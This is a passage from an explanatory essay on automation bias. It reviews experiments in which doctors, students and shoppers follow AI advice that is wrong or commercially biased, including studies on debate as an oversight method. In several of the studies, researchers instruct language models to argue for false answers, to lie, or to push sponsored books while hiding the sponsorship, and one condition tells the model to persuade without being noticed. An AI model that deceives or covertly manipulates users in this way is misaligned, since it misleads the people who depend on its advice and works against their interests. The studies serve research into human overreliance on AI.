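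The confidence ratings fit this account. In the group that answered first, physicians became less confident in their initial answers as the experiment went on, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement rather than the AI, and point out that initial confidence fell earlier than trust did. The timing is weak evidence, because trust ratings varied much more from one physician to another than confidence ratings did, which makes an early fall in trust harder to detect. Over the whole experiment, trust fell about as much (0.37 points) as confidence after seeing the recommendation (0.35).

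### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing means making a person commit to a judgement, or stop and respond, before accepting an AI's answer. Someone who sees the AI's answer first may interpret the evidence to fit it. Reaching their own conclusion first gives them something to compare the answer with, so they can treat it as a second opinion.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the best-known evidence for cognitive forcing. The technique reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than showing people explanations of its recommendations did, but there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. Most of the benefit went to people with a high "need for cognition", who are inclined to think hard about things. An organisation that used forcing might therefore improve the judgement of its most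 reflective staff and annoy the others.

The physicians who judged the heart sound before seeing the recommendation were doing this, and it did not help them. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, while the physicians who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The change in accuracy across the blocks differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount, but the last block is weaker evidence than it looks that forcing reduced accuracy. Each group had only 24 people, and their accuracy varied widely. The published averages and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 7 points for the 12.5-point difference in that block, so chance could have produced it.

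Forcing may have failed because it exposes a disagreement without supplying evidence to settle it. The physicians could replay the recording they had just heard, but they had no other instrument and no colleague to ask. They had only their own impression and a machine with a reported accuracy of 96%. The two experiments also made different comparisons. Buçinca and her colleagues compared forcing with explanations, while Schlicker and colleagues compared two orders of presenting a bare recommendation.

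In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, people also abandoned correct answers they had already committed to. Incorrect AI feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 points from their initial answers, and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points. The losses from incorrect feedback are modest, so committing to an answer first may offer some protection in other tasks. However, the study cannot show how the same people would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first.

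### Mammograms and years of experience

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gives more evidence about experience. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They also saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI. This rating was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

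| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still misrated more than half of the images.

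These figures probably overstate the danger in practice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, no real AI produced the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from one. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones and included no unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists. A wrong BI-RADS rating can also be only one category off, which is usually a much smaller mistake than missing a cancer.

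A study of a commercial AI product did measure how well readers performed without it. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published the study in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes it. Ten mammography readers judged cases without AI, and six weeks later with it. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives their median experience as 14 years. Among cancers the AI had failed to mark, the share that the typical reader found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers also looked at these cancers slightly less when the AI was on.

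The readers handled the AI's false alarms much better. When it had marked something suspicious on a healthy breast, they correctly cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% unaided, so they were not simply following its marks. A general reluctance to call patients back in the second round could have produced both changes, but the pattern also fits the distinction between commission and omission errors. A radiologist can examine a mark and dismiss it, but can guard against a missing mark only by searching the whole image as if the AI weren't there, which gives up much of the time it was meant to save.

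Wrong advice sometimes has a smaller effect. In a Milan study that AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reported in July 2026, radiologists followed deliberately incorrect recommendations in about a third of cases.

### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give a doctor a fluent argument for a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult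 the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the adjusted loss in diagnostic reasoning score on the other three was about 28 points.

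All the physicians had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it does show that a large weakness remained afterwards. The comparison group received good advice, so the trial measured how much worse flawed advice is than sound advice. The flawed advice was still correct in three of the six cases and could in principle have been better than no advice.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more specific warning. It gave 72 physicians with AI training access to ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, beside each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating derived from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher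 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). After the mammography experiment, Dratsch had similarly told RSNA, the radiologists' society, that showing the probability of each output could help.

Unlike a general warning, a traffic light can be red for the bad recommendations and green for the good ones. But the method may work less well outside a trial. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make them too. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material may make the same mistake, in which case the light will be green despite the error.

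Citations are another signal that might help a doctor judge a particular answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after reading CORA's answer and judging whether its sources supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

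When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. Physicians kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA, but in only eight of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already half persuaded by CORA may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources.

Checking the sources was still worthwhile, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians found support in a source and on 66% of the others. But CORA also selected the sources, so a citation can look like independent evidence when it isn't, as the missing IFF reply did to the Patriot crew. A careful reader who checks the citation may become more confident in a wrong answer.

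### Doctors who stop a dangerous dose

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) found that intensive-care doctors were much better at refusing bad advice. The 38 doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin for a patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, which were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for two, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give those doses.

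The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Those rates give a d' of about 1.5, compared with about 0.4 for the people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. In 92% of the unsafe cases, the doctors would have either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior or second opinion.

Several conditions favoured the doctors. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors had already named their own dose, so the gap was easy to see. They were under no time pressure. The researchers had also told them that nobody had yet evaluated the AI prospectively, which is a better reason for caution than the 96% accuracy figure in the heart-sound experiment.

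The doctors could also ask for a second opinion, which juniors did in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. Counting those requests, juniors stopped or referred 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. Asking a colleague lets a doctor act on a doubt without being certain, an option the physicians listening to heart sounds did not have. But colleagues can also undermine a correct refusal. The nurse made up to three scripted attempts to talk each doctor into accepting an unsafe recommendation, and two doctors, both junior, gave in.

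Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that they recognised the danger from the dose itself. They looked at the AI's screen about 37% more when its recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor to investigate. A moderately wrong dose would not stand out in the same way, and explanations may not make up for that. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

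Doctors who refuse an AI's recommendation may still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor's dose moved towards the AI's, as a share of the initial gap between the two. This share was not significantly smaller for unsafe recommendations than for safe ones. A doctor could therefore reject a dangerous dose but still prescribe something closer to it than they had first intended, and a record of refusals would not show this.

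### The cost of overruling good advice

If the intensive-care doctors reviewed the 1,000 recommendations in the earlier worked example, they would stop about 17 of the 20 harmful ones and 284 of the sound ones. Some of those 284 refusals might be reasonable, because nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. The loss from refusing sound advice is easier to measure in tasks with a known right answer. Chanda's physicians failed to adopt CORA's answer 36% of the time when they were wrong and it was right.

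Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it. Rejecting good advice may not explain the whole gap, because physicians who put their own questions to the model may not have obtained its best answers.

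More recent results are better for the physicians. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But the physician and the AI together showed no clear advantage over the AI alone in either order.

The heart-sound experiment allows a rough comparison of the harm and benefit of leaving the decision to physicians. In the first block, the AI alone would have been right on 90% of the sounds, and the physicians were right on 81%. In the last block, the AI alone would have been right on none, and the physicians were right on 58%. If an AI alternated between those two states and all errors were equally serious, physicians would make fewer errors than the AI alone only if the AI was in its failed state more than about 13% of the time. A rarer failure could still justify having a physician decide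 if a missed heart defect is much worse than a needless referral. But physicians who met the failure less often might also be less likely to catch it.

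## A chatbot adviser that is always wrong

The physicians who classified heart sounds never learned which of their answers were right, so they had little evidence to weigh against the AI's reported accuracy. Ground-truth feedback means learning afterwards, from an independent source, whether advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four preregistered experiments, people discussed reasoning questions with an adviser whose record ranged from always right to always wrong.

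### Five short conversations

The first experiment had 123 psychology students. Each answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question described a jar of sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10, and asked whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. The correct answer was day 9. The questions were hard, and students got only 49% right.

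Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. At the start, they gave every student a general warning that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged just over one. The student then answered the question again and saw the correct answer.

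The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer all four times with some students, twice with others, and never with others. Each student had answered the four questions very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. In every group, the adviser agreed with the student's first answer twice and disagreed twice.

The fifth conversation was the test. Whatever its record in the first four, the adviser disagreed with the student on a question the student was unsure about. About half the students had answered this question correctly, so the adviser was wrong for them and right for the rest. "Always wrong" therefore describes only what some students had seen in the first four conversations.

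A student who is unsure might change their answer even without the adviser's influence. Jones and colleagues therefore compared the results with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1. A student who is certain (c = 1) would never switch by chance, and one with no idea (c = 0) would switch half the time. Average confidence on the fifth question was 21%, so the baseline was about 40%. The formula is an assumption, because no group answered the same question twice without advice.

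### What feedback changed

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students and no feedback. The third, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made the adviser's task much harder. It ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Under these conditions, the chance baseline was only about 3%.

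The table shows how often students ended the fifth conversation with the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Student's confidence beforehand | Adviser had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |

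With feedback, students relied much less on the adviser that had misled them. Without it, the adviser's record had no detectable effect, and the 10-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance.

Even with feedback, the students in Experiment 1 reacted less than the evidence justified. Suppose a student starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the adviser is rigged to be wrong every time, and otherwise expects it to be right 80% of the time. An ordinary adviser would make four independent errors in a row with a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. After seeing four errors, the student should think it about 86% likely that the adviser is rigged, and should expect its next answer to be right only about 11% of the time. Yet 61% of students accepted that answer, significantly more than the 40% baseline. Following the adviser did them little harm, because its last answer was right about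 half the time, but they couldn't have known that.

The 67% in Experiment 3 may be the most worrying figure for someone who relies on human judgement. These students held a correct answer with about 95% confidence, had feedback on every question, and still let the adviser talk them out of it. Mercier and Bainbridge would disagree about a similar case, in which an adviser with a good record gives one piece of bad advice on a subject the person knows well. The result is closer to what Bainbridge would expect, but inattention cannot explain it, because the students were discussing the question they got wrong.

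Their decision to defer was also fairly reasonable. In the earlier conversations, the reliable adviser had twice contradicted one of their most confident answers, and both times the feedback had shown that the adviser was right. Their own confidence was a poor guide too, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. But although feedback on past advice protects people from a consistently bad adviser, it makes them more vulnerable to one that gives bad advice only when it matters.

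The failure without feedback is more surprising, because earlier researchers had found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without being told the answers. As Jones and colleagues recount, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the dates of historical events. Someone who knows roughly when the United States adopted its constitution can see that an adviser who suggests 1450 is incompetent. A bad adviser is much harder to spot when there are only two answers to choose from, and a fluent argument may make a bad answer seem plausible.

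Someone who knows a subject disagrees with a bad adviser more often than with a good one. The physicians listening to heart sounds had this clue, but the design of these experiments also removed it. Both advisers disagreed with the student exactly half the time during the first four conversations, so the student couldn't tell them apart by counting disagreements. The results therefore apply best to people who know little about the subject, who are also the most likely to ask for advice.

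### Suspicion that did not reach the decision

After the last conversation, the students rated the adviser on scales from 1 to 7. In Experiment 1, they gave the always-wrong adviser 2.5 for how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation, compared with 4.1 for the reliable one. They also correctly judged that it had been wrong more often (5.6 compared with 3.0). Yet they had adopted its answer 61% of the time. In Experiment 2, students without feedback still rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the reliable one (4.0 compared with 3.0), but followed both about equally.

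So participants in both experiments felt some suspicion, as did the students who underestimated Skitka's flight aid and followed it anyway. The ratings may exaggerate how suspicious people were at the time, because students gave them after deciding, when a direct question about errors would have prompted them to look back for some. If people can report doubts when asked about an adviser whose advice they followed, a survey that finds widespread scepticism about an AI system does not show that its users will refuse its advice.

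The students had more trouble saying why the adviser was wrong. The survey asked separately how likely it was that the adviser had made errors and that someone had intentionally instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer. In Experiment 1, the average ratings for the always-wrong adviser were 5.7 for errors and 5.9 for intentional instruction. The students weren't necessarily careless, since both explanations fit four wrong answers and the survey let them call both likely. But they had no basis for choosing the correct explanation, which was that the model had followed instructions to mislead them.

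An adviser that makes honest mistakes calls for different precautions from one that means to mislead. Honest mistakes tend to fall on subjects where the adviser lacks knowledge, so a person can learn where to rely on it. A deceptive adviser can answer every test question correctly and give bad advice only where that serves its purpose. Someone who mistakes deception for error may therefore check the adviser on a few easy questions and be reassured by the results.

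If each question has two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is, in theory, as useful as one that is always right. A student who noticed the pattern could get every question right by choosing the answer the adviser didn't recommend. The student would keep their original answer whenever the adviser disagreed with it. They would have to switch whenever the adviser agreed, which takes much more faith in the pattern.

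Few students seem to have learned to reverse the adviser's answers, though Jones and colleagues did not test this directly. By the fourth conversation of Experiment 1, after three rounds of feedback showing that the adviser was wrong, students who disagreed with it still adopted its answer 35% of the time. Reversing the answers would not work against a more careful deceiver that told the truth half the time, because its answers to such questions would give listeners no information. In Experiment 1, the adviser with that record still persuaded 80% of students in the last conversation.

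### Telling a true claim from a false one

People had some ability to resist false claims when they were already confident of the right answer and could discuss it. When the language model disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any track record, people across the four experiments accepted 82% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones. This is a sensitivity (d') of about 0.7, counting a rejected false claim as a hit. In the final conversations of Experiments 1, 2 and 4, where many people were unsure, they accepted 81% of true claims and 78% of false ones, and d' was only about 0.1.

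In a statistical model that Jones and colleagues fitted to these conversations, true claims had an advantage over false ones of about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Confidence helped mainly people whose first answer was right, and those who were confidently wrong remained fairly easy to correct. This supports Mercier's view that people check what they hear against what they know, and his admission that the check fails where they know little.

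However, people who rejected false claims did not conclude that the adviser was unreliable. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, students without feedback accepted 81% of the model's true claims and 48% of its false ones. Students with the always-wrong adviser therefore rejected its answers much more often than the others did, yet in the fifth conversation they followed it at least as readily. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to hold the disagreement against the adviser. Their small doubts did not add up, as they must for distrust to work as a safeguard.

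The usual baseline for how well people recognise lies told by other people comes from Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, which combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies, which gives a d' of about 0.2.

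With sensitivity that low, a judge suspicious enough to catch 67% of lies instead of 47% would also reject about 59% of true statements instead of 39%. If lies and truths are equally common, overall accuracy is 54% in both cases. In simulated job interviews, Toris and DePaulo (1984) found that interviewers led to expect dishonesty thought applicants were more deceptive in general, but were no better at detecting the ones who lied.

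Lie detection and advice-taking are different tasks, though. Most of the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review had only a speaker's words and manner to go on, while someone who receives an argument about a sourdough jar can check the arithmetic. The model's arguments also contained some clues, since it used calculations and appeals to scientific principles more often when defending a true answer than a false one. A suspicious reader might do better to work through the argument than to look for signs of dishonesty.

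### Bare hints and human advisers

In Experiment 3, half the students had no conversation and instead saw a single message claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no reasons. Overall, conversations persuaded students 42% of the time on the last question, and hints alone did so 17% of the time. Students who had feedback followed the hint 25% of the time when its source had always been right and 6% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 19% and 16%.

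The 6% was not significantly above the chance baseline, so feedback on bare hints was enough to make the bad source almost harmless. But a student who ignored every hint would have behaved the same way. Without the argument, people could also no longer tell true claims from false. In the first four rounds, students without feedback followed 25% of true hints and 32% of false ones. An argument therefore makes bad advice more persuasive but also gives people something to find fault with.

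Experiment 4 compared a language model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The 386 participants were adults recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to be advisers and told them which answer to argue for. Everyone who received advice also had feedback. Across all conversations, the person receiving advice ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was the model and 65% of the time when the adviser was human.

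Only the model was clearly more persuasive when it had a good record. In the last conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that human advisers who argued for the right answer often explained it badly. They made false statements in 35% of those conversations, compared with 5% for the model, so an adviser could look ignorant even when feedback confirmed the answer.

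People also seemed better at recognising bad advice from humans than from the model. In the last conversation, they accepted 65% of the human advisers' true claims and 33% of their false ones, a d' of about 0.8. For the model, the rates were 78% and 63%, a d' of about 0.4. The difference between the two kinds of adviser was not statistically significant. If it is real, it may be because humans find lying difficult. The human advisers did worst when arguing for a false answer they had rejected at the start, succeeding only 26% of the time. A model that can argue equally well for either side would not show this weakness, and people used to judging human advisers may still rely on it to detect bad advice.

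### Who resisted, and how far the results reach

Need for cognition, which also predicted who benefited from cognitive forcing, was the trait most clearly linked to resistance. In the first three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this scale were about four percentage points less likely to give in. Self-reported expertise in physics, logic or probability made no reliable difference. That fits the simulator and clinical studies, in which expertise alone was an unreliable defence, but this study had very few experts, with only 3% of the ratings at the advanced level.

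When the model flattered people in its first message, the odds that they ended up agreeing with it were about 2.5 times as high, after the researchers adjusted for how much each person had disagreed at the start. The researchers did not assign the flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. If it did, a person could watch for false statements and still miss what was influencing them.

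Resistance sometimes made the adviser give up. When defending a false answer, the models conceded in 11% of conversations with people who disagreed at the start and 2.6% of conversations with people who agreed. On the sourdough question, which is easy to settle by counting back one day, they conceded more than half the time. But every concession came from GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations, so people may not be able to count on newer models to abandon a false claim under pressure.

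The study's conditions probably made participants easier to mislead than they would be elsewhere. Participants earned nothing for a right answer, had no stake in the questions and could not look anything up. The first three experiments used students at one American university. Each person had only five short conversations, all in one session, while many people now talk to the same chatbot for months. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, and the version of GPT-5 tested dates from August 2025. A more capable model might argue better for a false answer, but users who knew it was usually right would also have a better reason to listen.

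The feedback, however, was unrealistically good because it was immediate, specific to the question and indisputable. Someone who takes an AI's advice on a pension or a diet may wait years for the result, and even then will not know how much the advice contributed. Jones and colleagues worry about this most in areas where people rely on AI too much, since prompt feedback may be least common there.

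### Answers in place of "I don't know"

Everyone in those experiments had to choose an answer. In ordinary life, a person who isn't sure can decline to decide, which gives them a chance to look for help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined how having an AI available affects people's use of that option. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question unanswered or say that they did not know.

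In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult a language model declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The rate without AI varied a good deal in the later experiments, but the rate with AI never rose above 8%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, and people declined only 1% unless money was at stake.

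People who had the AI also did worse. Without a reward for accuracy, they got about 9% of the questions right, compared with about 28% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people who were offered no reward reported an average confidence of 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it. Since people with the AI answered more questions and still got fewer right, some must have replaced an answer they knew, or could have worked out, with a wrong one from the model.

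These figures depend on how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted questions a language model would get wrong, so they picked visual details that people rarely write about online, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that failed on almost all of them. Three stronger models they also tried often answered five of the six correctly. The study therefore does not measure how accurate AI advice usually is, and a headline such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes advice that the researchers had made sure was bad.

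Marcoccia and her colleagues argue that relying on the advice cannot count as sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know it was wrong. Someone who has usually had good answers from chatbots, and doesn't know what colour a cartoon turtle is, has some reason to accept the chatbot's answer rather than say "I don't know". If the advice were usually right, the drop in "I don't know" answers would be an improvement. Marcoccia and her colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the drop is as large when the advice is good. Their experiments do show that people rarely treated their own ignorance as a reason to hold back from answering once they had seen the chatbot's answer.

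Money made people somewhat more careful. In three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. People with money at stake were right more often in all three experiments, and they asked for the AI's advice less often in the two where they had to request it. But in the experiment that reminded them of the payments before every question, they declined only 8% of the questions with the AI, compared with 41% without it. Under those rules, the average participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

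The stakes were tiny, and larger ones might have made more difference. Shaw and Nave (2026) found a similar pattern in experiments that secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. According to The Next Web, these people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time.

### Whether a second adviser can replace feedback

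If nobody can supply the right answer, a second adviser might at least show that the first one's answer is open to dispute. In one version, called debate, two copies of a powerful AI argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, so that each debater can expose the other's mistakes.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues (2024), was an influential early test. Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges who saw a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those without help. The judges could partly check the debaters' claims, because a program marked quotations that really came from the story. Khan and colleagues also tested a single adviser. Jones and colleagues note that, in that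 test, the advantage of arguing for the truth shrank as the adviser became more persuasive.

Later results with simpler forms of help have been less encouraging. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them talk to GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who consulted it were right 69% of the time. Others, who also saw the model's arguments for both answers, were right 73% of the time. This was not significantly different from the model alone, so they would have done no worse by accepting whatever it said. Each side of the debate had only one turn and could not reply to the other, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates.

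In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. For each question, they read a long answer by GPT-4 and could then research its claims online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions for questions to research. The suggestions made no overall difference. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

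Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The result weakens the argument that suspicion is useful because it leads people to check. The participants did check, using the internet, but they had read the model's answer first and knew little about the subjects. People who research a wrong answer will often find something that seems to support it, especially if they can't tell a relevant case or medical finding from an irrelevant one.

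The team also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who talked to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants were most accurate when they did not question the model, and less accurate the longer they talked to it. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy would beat either working alone, even if participants could not recognise when the model was wrong. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove that questioning the model did harm.

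A second adviser can also add pressure to agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. Each participant answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in 70% of cases, and a language model wrote explanations of their predictions.

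People did better with a small panel of advisers than with one, but enlarging the panel did not help further. When the advisers mostly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused. One dissenter may therefore be more useful than several more advisers who agree, because the dissent gives a person a specific reason to doubt a particular answer.

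How much weight agreement deserves depends on whether the advisers make their mistakes independently. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right in about 34% of cases and all three wrong in about 3%. A unanimous answer is then correct about 93% of the time, so following it is sensible. If the three are copies of one model that always answer alike, their unanimous answer is still right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba drew their advisers from models trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors were probably somewhat related. A user who consults two chatbots usually can't tell how closely related the two are.

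## A shopping assistant that works for the seller

In the experiments with false answers, the language model gained nothing when people believed it, but the company behind a commercial chatbot may earn money from its advice. Large language models are expensive to run, and OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort". A company whose assistant recommends products can therefore have an interest that conflicts with the shopper's. Mercier would expect shoppers to cope well once they know about this conflict.

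### How a rational listener treats a biased adviser

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an adviser who has information a listener needs to make a decision, but who prefers a somewhat different decision than the listener does. The adviser can say anything without penalty, the listener can't verify it, and both know how far their interests differ.

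Suppose a shopper wants to spend the right amount on a mattress. Any amount from $0 to $1,000 is equally likely to be right, and only the shop's adviser knows which is. The adviser wants the shopper to spend $100 more than the right amount. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the difference between what the shopper spends and what they want the shopper to spend.

If the shopper believed exact figures, the adviser would add $100 to each one. A shopper who expected this would subtract $100, the adviser would then add more, and soon no exact figure would be believable. But the adviser can still credibly say whether the right amount is below or above $300. A shopper who hears "below" spends $150 and one who hears "above" spends $650, the middle of each range. If the right amount is exactly $300, the adviser wants the shopper to spend $400, which is equally far from $150 and $650.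 If the right amount is lower, the adviser prefers $150, and if it is higher, $650, so the adviser has no reason to lie.

If b is the gap between what the adviser and the shopper want, as a share of the whole range, the adviser can credibly use at most N categories, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1. Here b is 0.1, so N is 2. A gap of $10 would allow seven categories. A gap of $250 or more allows only one, so the shopper learns nothing and should spend $500 whatever the adviser says.

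A rational listener discounts a biased adviser's words according to the size of the adviser's conflict of interest. The listener learns less than they would from an honest adviser but is not systematically fooled. This works only if the listener knows about the conflict and roughly how large it is. An assistant that always promotes the sponsored book, whatever the reader's tastes, is an extreme case because its enthusiasm contains no information about which book is best. A reader who understood this would ignore the enthusiasm and choose the sponsored book no more often than any other.

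### Choosing one book from a catalogue

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how readers respond, using 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and chose one, believing they would receive it after the study. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books it showed them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were as good as the others on average. People who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

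The experiment had five conditions:

- **Search:** participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
- **Neutral chatbot:** a chatbot offered five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuading chatbot:** the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never to mention the sponsorship.
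- **Labelled chatbot:** the chatbot pushed just as strongly, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.
- **Concealing chatbot:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
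| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealing chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

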